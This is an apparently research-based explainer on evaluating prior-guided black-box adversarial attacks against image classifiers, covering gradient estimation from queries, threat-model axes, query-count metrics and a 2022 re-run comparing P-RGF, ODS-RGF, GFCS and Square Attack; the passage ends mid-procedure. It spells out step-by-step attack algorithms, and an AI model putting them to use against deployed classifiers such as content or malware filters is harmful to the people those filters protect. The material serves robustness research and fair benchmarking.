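# Fair comparison and threat-model assumptions in evaluating prior-guided black-box attacks

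## Surrogates, queries and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually a faint pattern of pixel changes that a person would miss. A black-box attack produces such images without access to the classifier's internals. The attacker either queries the classifier with images and reads its replies, or works without any replies. Some black-box attacks, called prior-guided attacks, also use a second classifier, whose internals the attacker can inspect, for hints about which changes are likely to work. Papers that propose these attacks usually include a table showing that the new attack needs fewer queries than older ones.

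The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker had before sending the first one, so tables of query counts need careful reading. The target model is the classifier under attack, which the attacker can query but not inspect. A surrogate model is one the attacker can inspect fully and uses to guess how the target behaves.

### Goals, bounds and families of attack

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the target model. The attacker wants a small change δ that makes f misclassify x + δ, where "small" means that some norm of δ is at most a preset bound ε. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) name L∞ and L2 as the usual norms in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.

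Papers on prior-guided attacks have often used an L2 bound of √(0.001·D), where D is the number of values in the image, each between 0 and 1. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) used it in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* to test P-RGF, one of the first prior-guided attacks. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) used it in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy* to compare P-RGF with its successors. A 224×224 colour image has D = 150,528, so the bound is about 12.3. If the perturbation is spread evenly, each value can change by about 3% of its range, or about eight steps on a 0–255 scale.

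An untargeted attack succeeds if the target assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder, especially without feedback. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested both kinds on five classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the attack used a single surrogate, at most 4% of the targeted images received the intended label from any other model. Using four surrogates raised that to between 11% and 46% on the fifth, held-out model. The untargeted images made with four surrogates had little more than half the distortion, yet the held-out model classified at most 6% of them correctly. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about targeted attacks from a success rate for untargeted ones.

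The earliest black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which build the altered image on surrogates and send it to the target without using any feedback from the target. According to Lord and his co-authors, the field accepted that transfer was unreliable, and in 2017 and 2018 several groups dropped the surrogate and assumed instead that the target returns a score for every class. These surrogate-free attacks use only the target's replies. Prior-guided attacks arrived around 2019 and combined the two approaches, using surrogate gradients or other learned information to choose which queries to send.

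In their systematization of knowledge (*SoK*) paper, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call attacks that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid" and distinguish two ways of combining them. In some attacks, the surrogate supplies a good starting image or a better set of directions to try. In others, the attacker uses the target's replies to update the surrogate, either by retraining it or by reweighting the members of an ensemble.

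### One step of a score-based attack

Class scores carry more information than a bare label because they shift a little with every small change to the image. The attacker condenses them into a loss L, a number that rises as the image approaches misclassification. The gap between the best wrong class and the correct one is a common choice. The gradient of L at x is the direction in pixel space along which the loss climbs fastest. Someone with the model's code and weights can compute it directly. An outsider estimates it from score differences:

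1. Submit the current image and record L(x).
2. Pick a direction u of length 1 and submit x + σu, where σ is a small number.
3. Compute (L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ. This approximates the slope of the loss along u, which is the component of the gradient in that direction.
4. Repeat for q directions, multiply each direction by its slope and add up the results. The sum, up to a scale factor, is the estimated gradient.
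5. Move the image a fixed distance along the estimate, pull it back inside the bound if it has strayed out, and start again from the new image.

Early score-based attacks estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time, using two queries per value, one on each side. For D = 150,528, a complete gradient would take 301,056 queries. Sampling random directions takes fewer, since the attacker can stop after a few dozen and accept a rough estimate. Cheng, Dong and their co-authors used 50 directions per step and moved the image a distance of 2, so about six steps in a straight line would take it from the centre of the allowed region to the edge.

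Rough estimates are good enough. In the same experiments, the attack with purely random directions and no surrogate fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, on 99.8% of images, using an average of 749 queries, or roughly fifteen steps, per success.

### What a surrogate is worth

The quality of an estimate is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers slopes measured along q random directions that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. It shows that the best way to use these slopes is to project the gradient onto the space that the directions span. Step 4 does this when the directions are perpendicular.

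The expected quality follows from a symmetry argument. Scale the true gradient to length 1. Its squared components along any complete set of D perpendicular directions add up to 1. The directions are random, so none has an advantage over the others and each accounts for 1/D on average. The q that the attacker has measured account for q/D, and that sum is exactly the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient:

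expected squared cosine = q / D

For q = 50 and D = 150,528, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.00033, which gives a cosine of about 0.018. The attack still works even though the estimate typically points about 89 degrees away from the true gradient.

Squared cosines are a sensible unit of comparison because the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to them. In the 2021 analysis, which covers smooth convex functions, doubling q halves the number of steps needed and leaves the total number of queries unchanged. A classifier's loss is not convex, so the theorem can't be used to predict how long a real attack will take, although the formula for a single step does not require convexity.

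Now suppose the attacker has a surrogate. Its gradient at the current image costs no queries at all. If that gradient has cosine a with the target's gradient, its squared cosine is a², and the number of random directions that would do equally well solves q/D = a²:

q = a²D

With a = 0.1 and D = 150,528, the attacker saves about 1,505 queries at every step. An alignment of 0.1 means the two gradients are 84 degrees apart, but this is still far better than a random direction in so large a space.

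A prior-guided attack usually keeps some random directions as well. It spends one extra query measuring the slope along the surrogate's gradient, and the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate, as Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove, is

a² + (1 − a²) · q / (D − 1)

With a = 0.1 and q = 50, this gives 0.0103, which is 31 times the value for the 50 random directions alone. The second term also shows that a useless surrogate (a = 0) does little damage, since it wastes only one query per step. P-RGF estimates a during the attack and adjusts its reliance on the surrogate accordingly. By its formula, with q = 50 and D = 150,528, it stops using random directions entirely once a exceeds roughly 0.026.

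A cosine of 0.1 is probably generous for ordinary pairs of models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between pairs of its five ImageNet classifiers, with the highest for two networks of the same ResNet design. Squaring these values and multiplying by D makes the surrogate's gradient equivalent to between 15 and 241 queries per step. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the paper averages the cosine over images and the average of a square is never below the square of the average. The cosine a also changes during an attack. In the P-RGF experiments, the surrogate's gradient helped most at the start and became less useful as the image moved.

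The value of a belongs to a pair of models, and the same attack can look brilliant or mediocre depending on the pair:

- *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared gradient cosines with the alterations that attacks produced. The higher the cosine between surrogate and target, the more closely an alteration built on the surrogate resembled one built directly on the target.
- *RobustBlack* (2024) averaged gradient cosines over 1,000 ImageNet images. Targets with training against adversarial examples lined up better with surrogates that had such training than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes.
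- *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the consequence in success rates. A standard momentum-based transfer attack with four ResNet surrogates fooled VGG-16 on 90.8% of images, ViT-B/16 (a transformer, so a different architecture) on 52.9%, and an adversarially trained transformer on 16.3%.

The query count of a prior-guided attack depends partly on the surrogate. Two papers that use different surrogates can report different counts for the same algorithm. If a paper gives a surrogate to its own attack but not to the baseline, its attack gains an advantage of what may be hundreds of queries per step.

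### Four axes of a threat model

A threat model is the stated list of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Suya, Suri and their co-authors surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, and sorted them along four axes by what each assumes about the attacker's knowledge and access.

The first is *query access*, which is whether the attacker can query the target and adapt to the replies before submitting the final image. Someone trying to get malware past a company's internal filter may have no query access. An attacker who has the model on their own hardware, sealed in an encrypted enclave, may be able to query it without limit.

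*Feedback* applies only when the attacker can query the target. A label-only target returns the predicted class. A top-k target returns scores for the k most likely classes, as many commercial services do. A target with complete feedback returns a score for every class. The term "score-based" covers both top-k and complete feedback, but nearly all score-based attacks assume scores for every class.

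*Data quality* is how much the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data, in images or labels. The survey defines overlap in terms of distributions, so two separate samples of the same kind of photograph, with the same set of labels, overlap completely. The other levels are partial overlap and no overlap.

*Data quantity* has two levels, enough to train a useful model and not enough. The second includes having nothing.

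Pretrained models do not fit neatly into this scheme, so Suya and colleagues add them as a sub-axis. An attacker who downloads a pretrained ImageNet classifier has collected no data but benefits from the data used to train it. The survey therefore classifies the attacker's data quantity as "insufficient" and takes the quality level from the surrogate's training data.

The grid below simplifies the survey's table. "Insufficient" includes attackers with no data at all.

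| Data overlap | Data quantity | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient | attacks exist | attacks exist | one attack | attacks exist |
| None | Sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial | Insufficient | attacks exist | empty | empty | one attack |
| Partial | Sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete | Insufficient | attacks exist | attacks exist | empty | most prior-guided attacks |
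| Complete | Sufficient | attacks exist | attacks exist | empty | attacks exist |

Most prior-guided attacks assume the same threat model, with interactive queries, access to all scores, complete overlap, no data of their own and a pretrained surrogate. This setting favours the attacker, who sees every score and holds a model that learned the same task from the same kind of images. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still trains its surrogates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and attacks classifiers for the same two datasets.

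Half of the 24 cells are empty. They include all eight cells for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps partly or not at all with the target's. According to the survey, this may be the most relevant situation in practice, because anyone can gather roughly similar pictures from the internet and few can sample from a company's private training set. The other four are the label-only cell for partial overlap with little data and three top-k cells. Only one surveyed attack was designed for top-k scores.

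The grid contains no label-only attack that uses a pretrained surrogate under complete overlap. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) has since taken up this combination, but in 2019 the P-RGF paper had already cited a label-only attack by Brunner and colleagues that used surrogate gradients. Gaps in the grid therefore reflect both how the survey classified attacks and what researchers had tried.

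Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could realistically have both complete scores and a good surrogate. Lord and colleagues call the question controversial and say they are agnostic, since they are interested in how easy the problem becomes under that assumption. Attacks can be compared without settling this question, but all the attacks in a table must first share the same threat model, and often they do not. Suya and colleagues overturned one published ranking simply by giving the surrogate-free baseline the surrogates that its rival had.

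Two attacks in the same cell of the grid are not necessarily comparable, because the grid omits the norm bound, the choice of images, the query budget and the effort put into tuning each attack. A matched comparison holds these equal, along with the surrogates and the feedback.

### Success rates and query counts

Every experiment sets a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image before the attempt counts as a failure. A budget of 10,000 is common for untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The success rate is the share of attacked images that are misclassified within both the query budget and the limit on how much the image may change. The images should be ones that the target classifies correctly before the attack, since otherwise some would count as successes without being changed. Lord et al. drew 2,000 such images for each target.

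Papers usually report an average number of queries along with the success rate, and very often they average over successful attempts only. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 images, using 50 queries on each, and fails on the other 10. Attack B succeeds on the same 90 images with 50 queries each, and on the other 10 with 950 queries each. B then averages 140 queries to A's 50, so it looks less efficient even though it matches A on 90 images and succeeds on the 10 where A fails.

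| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 100% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 50 | 140 |
| Median queries, successes only | 50 | 50 |
| Mean queries per attempted image | 1,045 | 140 |

B does everything that A does and more, yet its mean over successes is nearly three times as high, because the hard images enter B's average and drop out of A's. The last row charges failures for what they cost. With a success rate s, a mean m over successes and a budget of B queries, the cost per attempted image is

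s · m + (1 − s) · B

For attack A, that is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,045. The formula assumes that a failing attack uses its entire query budget, as most query-based attacks do. If an attack stops early, only the queries it sent should count.

The same reversal occurs in published results. Against VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues list an older surrogate-free attack, Bandits-TD, at 278 queries per success and P-RGF at 331, so the older attack appears to need fewer queries. Their success rates, however, were 94.9% and 99.6%. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the averages become about 774 per attempted image for Bandits-TD and 370 for P-RGF. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) averages over successes in the main paper but makes this correction in its supplement, setting every failure to 10,000 queries. In the corrected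 figures, the full attack, SWITCH, has a lower mean and median than its simplified variant because its success rate is higher.

Counting failures at the full query budget makes the mean depend on an arbitrary choice of budget. With a limit of 1,000 queries, attack A in the example would average 145 queries per image and B would still average 140, almost a tie. Below 950, the two are indistinguishable. A mean that includes failures should therefore always be reported with its budget, and two such means are comparable only if their budgets match.

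Lord et al. report median query counts rather than means, because most images take few queries and the few that take thousands can dominate an average. The median is steadier, but it stays the same no matter how many queries the harder half of the images need, or whether the attacks on them succeed at all. Their attack first tries the surrogate's gradient and falls back on other surrogate directions when that fails. Against VGG-16 with one surrogate, it succeeded on 99.9% of images with a median of 6 queries. Without the fallback, it succeeded on only 58.55%, but the median was still 6.

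Plotting the share of images solved against the number of queries spent avoids most of these problems, because a reader can see which attack is ahead at any budget. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) includes such curves up to a limit of 5,000 queries, and also plots the average number of queries per solved image that each attack had used when it reached a given success rate. In the worked example, the curves for A and B would coincide up to 90%, where A's would stop.

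Small image sets also make attacks hard to compare. *Contract And Conquer* evaluates on 100 images per dataset, so a success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. Many prior-guided attacks succeed on more than 98% of images, and at that level a difference of about one point between two attacks on 100 images could easily be due to chance.

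## A 2022 re-run in which default settings explained much of the progress

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the classifier ResNet-152 as the surrogate. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), Tashiro, Song and Ermon tested two rival attacks on 300 images, using either one surrogate or a set of four. In 2022, Lord and colleagues ran all three attacks and several others in one framework, with the same images, surrogates and perturbation bound. They also reran two of the attacks with different settings, and the settings often mattered more than the algorithm.

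### How each attack picks its directions

P-RGF stands for "prior-guided random gradient-free". Like the basic score-based attack, it measures slopes along q directions and adds them up, but it tilts those directions towards the surrogate's gradient. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Estimate a, the cosine between v and the target's gradient. This is the slope along v, which takes one extra query, divided by the length of the target's gradient.
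3. From a, q and D, compute a weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. If λ is 1, move along v and skip the sampling.
5. Otherwise, draw q directions of the form u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r, where r is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. Measure the slope along each u, multiply each u by its slope, and average.

The attacker estimates the gradient's length in step 2 from a few random directions. The squared slope along a random direction is, on average, the gradient's squared length divided by D, so the attacker can multiply the mean squared slope by D and take the square root. Cheng and her co-authors used 10 random directions and repeated the measurement only every tenth step, because the length changes slowly.

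The weight λ reaches 1 when

a² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)

P-RGF gains much from its surrogate only when it adapts λ to each image. Against VGG-16, it averaged 749 queries per success with no surrogate, 710 with λ fixed at 0.5, 624 with λ fixed at 0.05, and 331 with the adaptive λ.

Tashiro and colleagues started from a different observation. A random change to the pixels barely moves a classifier's scores, so most random directions waste a query. They proposed output diversified sampling (ODS), which draws only directions that the surrogate responds to. Let g be a surrogate that returns C class scores, and let w be a list of C random numbers between −1 and 1. The ODS direction is

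d(x, g, w) = ∇ₓ(wᵀg(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀg(x))‖₂

The method weights the surrogate's class scores at random, adds them up, takes the gradient of the sum and scales it to length 1. Every such direction is a weighted sum of the C class-score gradients. For an ImageNet classifier with 299×299 inputs, such as Inception-v3, this reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to at most 1,000.

The reduction helps only if the target responds to the same directions as the surrogate. To check this, Tashiro and his co-authors generated ODS perturbations on VGG-19 and tested them on ResNet-50. The outputs differed by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.07 for Gaussian noise of the same size. When they used random networks as surrogates, the extra diversity disappeared.

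They built ODS into two existing score-based attacks. ODS-RGF estimates the gradient from slopes as before, but along ODS directions. SimBA-ODS modifies SimBA, a surrogate-free attack that never estimates a gradient. SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set and tries a step of fixed length along it. If the loss rises, it keeps the new image. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that also fails, it moves on to another direction. SimBA-ODS follows the same procedure but uses a new ODS direction each time. Each direction takes one or two queries.

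Lord and colleagues added an attack of their own, GFCS, short for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The coimage is the space that the surrogate's class-score gradients span, which is where ODS directions come from. The loop is short:

1. Start from the original image, with all surrogates on a list.
2. Take a surrogate off the list at random and compute the gradient of its loss at the current image, scaled to length 1.
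3. Try a step of length 2 along that gradient, pull the image back inside the bound if necessary, and query the target. If the target's loss has not risen, try the opposite step.
4. If either step raises the loss, keep the new image, put all surrogates back on the list and return to step 2. If neither does, take the next surrogate.
5. Once the list is empty, draw ODS directions from randomly chosen surrogates and try each in the same way until one raises the loss. Then refill the list and return to step 2.
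6. Stop when the target misclassifies the image or the query budget runs out.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the score of the runner-up class minus the score of the top class. The target model's ranking determines these two classes, even when the attacker evaluates the loss on a surrogate. The gradient of this loss is an ODS direction with weight 1 on the runner-up, −1 on the top class and 0 on all others. GFCS is therefore SimBA-ODS with the most promising direction tried first.

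SWITCH, an attack from 2020, also tries the surrogate's gradient first, but it falls back on a gradient estimated from random directions in pixel space. Lord and his co-authors attribute the large gap between SWITCH's results and their own to that fallback. But they did not include SWITCH in their framework, so other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

### One framework for all the attacks

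The targets were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Every attack on a given target used the same 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, a budget of 10,000 queries per image and an L2 bound of √(0.001·D). The surrogate was either ResNet-152 alone, as in the P-RGF paper, or the four models used by Tashiro et al.: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. All were ready-made pretrained models.

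Lord and colleagues also fixed less visible problems in earlier practice that affected the results. The original SimBA has no perturbation bound, and some evaluations ran it unchanged, then counted a failure whenever the final image lay outside the bound. Lord and colleagues instead pulled the image back inside after every step so that the attack could continue. They also found code that gave Inception-v3's 299×299 images to surrogates built for 224×224 without resizing them. Such surrogates still run, but they receive every feature at the wrong scale, so Lord and colleagues added resizing for all the attacks. Nobody had released code for ODS-RGF, so its results depend on their own implementation.

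The table gives the median number of queries, with the success rate in brackets. The first three columns use ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, and the last uses the set of four surrogates.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, default step 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) | 227 (96.65%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) | 29 (100%) |
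| P-RGF, default settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) | 232 (99.15%) |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) | 60 (99.60%) |
| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) | 77 (100%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) | not run |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | code crashed | 27 (99.45%) | not run |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) | 9 (99.40%) |
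| GFCS without the fallback | 6 (58.55%) | 4 (75.90%) | failure (38.25%) | 9 (80.20%) |

SimBA++ and LeBA come from a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues. SimBA++ uses the surrogate's gradient to choose which pixels to change and occasionally tries a direct transfer. LeBA also updates the surrogate, which in this experiment was done beforehand on 1,000 other images. GFCS has the lowest median query count on every target, but its lead over these two is sometimes small. On ResNet-50, its median was 4 queries and SimBA++'s was 5, each with a standard error of about half a query.

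### Same algorithm, different settings

The two SimBA-ODS rows differ only in step length. Making the step ten times longer cut the median query count by a factor of about eight on all three targets and raised every success rate. GFCS also uses the longer step. On VGG-16, its median is 6 queries, compared with 117 for SimBA-ODS at the default step length and 15 at the longer one. Comparing GFCS with the default version would therefore suggest a nearly twentyfold reduction, although the reduction at equal step length is 2.5-fold. The longer step accounts for 102 of the 111 queries saved, and trying the gradient first accounts for the other 9.

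The short step was a reasonable choice for the experiment it came from. Tashiro and colleagues took it from the SimBA paper, and in their main comparison with SimBA they set no bound and reported both the number of queries and the size of the final perturbation, which short steps help to keep down. SimBA-ODS finished with a median L2 size of 1.40, about half of SimBA's 2.95. In the 2022 framework, the bound for a 224×224 image is about 12.3, and a perturbation of size 1.4 counts for no more than one of size 12. Short steps can therefore waste queries under that objective, even when the algorithm, the target and the surrogates stay the same.

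Lord and colleagues re-ran P-RGF with two settings changed at once, replacing the 50 directions per estimate and step length of 2 specified in the P-RGF paper with ODS-RGF's 10 directions and step length of 0.5. With each method at its own defaults, ODS-RGF looked clearly better, with a median of 33 queries on ResNet-50 against P-RGF's 62. With ODS-RGF's settings, P-RGF's median fell to 16, with one extra failure in 2,000 images. ODS-RGF kept a small lead on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, but the settings accounted for well over 90% of the gap seen there at the defaults. With four surrogates and the new settings, P-RGF had the lower median on both ResNet-50 (24 against 44) and Inception-v3 (60 against 77).

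The number of directions probably matters so much because it affects both how many queries a step takes and how often P-RGF skips sampling. With 10 directions, a step of ODS-RGF takes 11 queries, one for the current image and one for each direction, so its medians of 33, 44 and 77 correspond to exactly three, four and seven steps. An attack that measures 50 slopes before each step can't match those medians unless it skips the sampling on many images. P-RGF skips it when λ reaches 1, which happens at a lower cosine when q is small. For a 224×224 image, lowering q from 50 to 10 lowers that cosine from about 0.026 to about 0.011, near the bottom of the 0.01 to 0.04 range measured between ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With the smaller q, P-RGF probably follows the surrogate alone on many steps, using one or two queries for each, plus occasional queries to measure the gradient's length.

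The 2020 comparison is harder to explain this way. Tashiro and colleagues list 10 directions and a step of 0.5 for their own test of P-RGF against ODS-RGF, and describe these as the P-RGF paper's settings, although Cheng and colleagues report 50 and 2. If Tashiro and colleagues ran P-RGF with the values they list, the two attacks had equal settings, and default settings can't explain why ODS-RGF averaged only 133 queries on ResNet-50 to P-RGF's 211.

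The earlier experiment also differed in using ResNet-34 as the surrogate, 300 images, and means instead of medians. The choice of average alone could reverse the order of the two attacks. P-RGF needs very few queries on images where the surrogate's gradient works, which lowers its median, but it has to return to random directions where the gradient doesn't, which raises its mean. Settling this would require means and medians for both attacks with the same surrogate, which neither paper reports.

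The 2022 re-run did not tune every attack equally. Lord and his co-authors chose GFCS's step length by a small grid search on images outside the test set and kept it fixed for all targets. They used better settings for rival attacks where they found them, but for ODS-RGF they report only the published settings. On VGG-16, ODS-RGF takes four steps of 0.5 on the median image, which move it by at most 2, although the attack may move it by about 12.3. Longer steps or fewer directions might well lower the median number of queries, so the table gives only an upper limit on what ODS-RGF needs.

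### What the fallback and the surrogates contribute

In the last row of the table, GFCS uses only the surrogates' loss gradients and ends the attack once they stop working. On VGG-16, the success rate drops to 58.55% with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, but only from 100% to 98.65% with four surrogates. Using several surrogates makes the fallback much less necessary, because when one gradient fails, another often succeeds.

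Moving from one surrogate to four also changed how closely the surrogates were related to VGG-16. The single surrogate, ResNet-152, belongs to a different family, whereas the set of four includes VGG-19, a close relative. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the gradients alone succeeded on 75.90% of images against its relative ResNet-50, the highest rate among the three targets. Inception-v3 has no relative in either set, so it gives a cleaner estimate of what extra surrogates add. The success rate against it without the fallback rose from 38.25% with one surrogate to 80.20% with four.

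Architectural similarity between surrogate and target probably also explains why more surrogates sometimes hurt. Against ResNet-50, replacing ResNet-152 with the set of four surrogates raised the median query count for every attack that used random or ODS directions. The median rose from 91.5 to 108.5 for default SimBA-ODS, from 33 to 44 for ODS-RGF, and from 16 to 24 for P-RGF with the new settings. The only ResNet in the set is the much shallower ResNet-34, and the other three surrogates come from different families. A paper that reports results for only one pairing of target and surrogates could therefore suggest that a larger set helps or that it hurts, depending on the pairing.

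Lord and colleagues also counted how many queries each part of GFCS used. A large share of images needed only 1 to 10 queries, almost all for surrogate gradients. On the images that needed both parts, the fallback typically used about ten times as many queries as the gradients. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, only a minority of images need the fallback, but it uses many queries on each, so removing it lowers the success rate without changing the median query count. On Inception-v3 with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, about 60% of images need the fallback, and most attacks fail without it.

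A further experiment tested whether an attacker needs a surrogate's gradient at the current image, or whether a good fixed list of directions is enough. It ran SimBA along the principal components of adversarial perturbations collected for a sample of images, that is, the perpendicular directions that best reconstruct those perturbations. These directions worked better than changing one pixel value at a time, but only about as well as SimBA's usual low-frequency wave patterns, which need no surrogate. GFCS was far more efficient than any of these. The paper concludes that surrogates are probably necessary for this level of performance, because their gradients change with the image. The experiment covered only SimBA-style searches, so it does not rule out a different kind of surrogate-free attack that does as well.

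### The case for medians, and its price

Lord and his co-authors do not report mean query counts, because a few very long attacks would dominate them. With GFCS, many attacks end within ten queries and a few run to thousands, so the mean would fall in between, where there are hardly any attacks.

Their medians also treat failures sensibly. For GFCS without the fallback against Inception-v3, the table lists "failure" instead of a number because fewer than half of the attacks succeeded. This shows that the median is taken over all attempted images, with failures ranked behind every success. Failing on hard images therefore can't lower an attack's median, though it could lower a mean taken only over successes.

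The median does not reflect how many queries an attack spends on its hardest images, which may matter to an attacker who wants every image. Against Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 18 queries but failed on 1.40% of images. At 10,000 queries each, those failures alone add 140 queries to the mean per attempted image. ODS-RGF had a median of 77 but failed on 0.05% of images, which adds 5. Its mean per attempted image could therefore be lower than that of GFCS, but the medians and success rates are not enough to determine this, since the mean also depends on how many queries the slow successes took.

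The curves that Lord and colleagues plot alongside the table show GFCS ahead at low query counts, but some rivals eventually solve slightly more images. They attribute the shortfall to SimBA-ODS, GFCS's fallback, and expect that replacing it with ODS-RGF would remove most of the failures. They kept SimBA-ODS for simplicity.

### How easy the problem is, and under what conditions

The paper's title calls these attacks easy because a simple algorithm fools the target classifiers on nearly every image within a handful of queries. The paper argues that if researchers adopt this disputed threat model, they should know how little difficulty remains in it. It also concludes that the surrogates and the targets respond to very similar features, since GFCS succeeds while relying entirely on directions from the surrogates.

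Additional experiments tested how far the result extends:

- *A tighter bound.* With an L2 bound of 5, less than half the original, GFCS still led at low query counts on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With one surrogate, its final success rate and that of SimBA-ODS were slightly below those of some rivals, including ODS-RGF.
- *Smaller images.* On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, ResNet-110 was the target and the much smaller ResNet-20 the surrogate. Every attack succeeded on every image well within the budget, so only speed separated them.
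- *A hardened target.* Against an Inception-v3 with training on single-step adversarial examples, GFCS was again the most efficient attack on 800 images. This was a mild test, because the network was already known to be vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone with access to its internals.

Targeted attacks were harder. The test used a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 images and gave the attacks four surrogates. GFCS still performed much better than SimBA-ODS, the only rival with usable code for targeted attacks. But more than half of the images needed the fallback at least once, and without it the attack would have failed on most of them. By contrast, gradient transfer alone had succeeded on 98.65% of images in the untargeted attack on VGG-16 with four surrogates.

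These results are all for L2 bounds, and the value of a surrogate can be very different under L∞. In Tashiro and colleagues' experiments, ODS-RGF with four surrogates averaged 144 queries in untargeted L2 attacks on ResNet-50, compared with 647 for Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Under an L∞ bound, Square Attack used fewer queries, averaging 60 compared with 78 for ODS-RGF. The 2022 targets and surrogates were also all convolutional networks trained on the same task. Lord and his co-authors leave open whether some classes of networks are so different from one another that the attack stops working.

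Lord and colleagues released code with instructions for reproducing their main results. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) took its version of P-RGF from that release and compared GFCS with a new attack, BASES, which adjusts the weights of a surrogate ensemble based on the target's outputs. Both attacks had the same 20 surrogates. The paper converted GFCS to an L∞ bound and tried six step lengths, from 0.0005 to 0.2, before choosing 0.005. BASES still needed fewer queries, and the paper attributes this to BASES using all 20 surrogates for every query, while GFCS uses one at a time.

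They agreed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers are easy. With equal weights on all 20 surrogates, the first image they sent fooled the target more than 94% of the time, before the attack had used any of the target's replies.

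## Giving the baseline the same surrogates

An attacker who has surrogates can send a transferred image first, as BASES did, and start searching only if it fails. Any query-based attack can begin this way, including Square Attack, which normally uses no surrogates and had performed worse than ODS-RGF in a 2020 paper by Tashiro and colleagues. When Suya and colleagues added this step to Square Attack, its average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's 1,242.

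### The comparison that favoured ODS-RGF

Tashiro and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images, giving ODS-RGF their usual four surrogates and Square Attack none. The 1,242 and 2,317 come from targeted attacks under an L∞ bound of 0.05, with a random wrong class for each image and a limit of 60,000 queries. Suya and colleagues do not state the attack goal or norm beside their table, but their numbers for both attacks match these 2020 results to the last digit. Both attacks are random, so a new run would almost never give the same averages. Suya and colleagues evidently copied the two older results and ran only the new attack.

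Tashiro and his co-authors compared these attacks in three other settings. In untargeted attacks, Square Attack did better under L∞ and ODS-RGF did better under L2. In targeted L2 attacks, Square Attack averaged 11,647 queries and ODS-RGF averaged 1,285. Suya and colleagues did not try their stronger baseline under L2.

ODS-RGF's lead in the targeted L∞ test also depends on how one counts failures. It failed on 7 of the 300 images (a 97.7% success rate), whereas Square Attack succeeded on all of them. The 2020 averages evidently leave failures out. In another experiment with a limit of 10,000 queries, the paper lists an average of 2,971 queries for an attack that succeeded on 25% of images, but the failures alone would have added 7,500 to an average that included them. Counting each of ODS-RGF's seven failures as 60,000 queries raises its average to about 2,610 queries per attempted image,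 compared with Square Attack's 2,317. By that measure, the baseline was slightly ahead even without surrogates, although the difference depends on only seven images.

### How Square Attack searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed a random search that never estimates a gradient. Under an L∞ bound ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full ε, choosing the sign at random.
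2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, draw a new random sign and set the shift to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
3. Query the target. If the change brings the image closer to success, keep it. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

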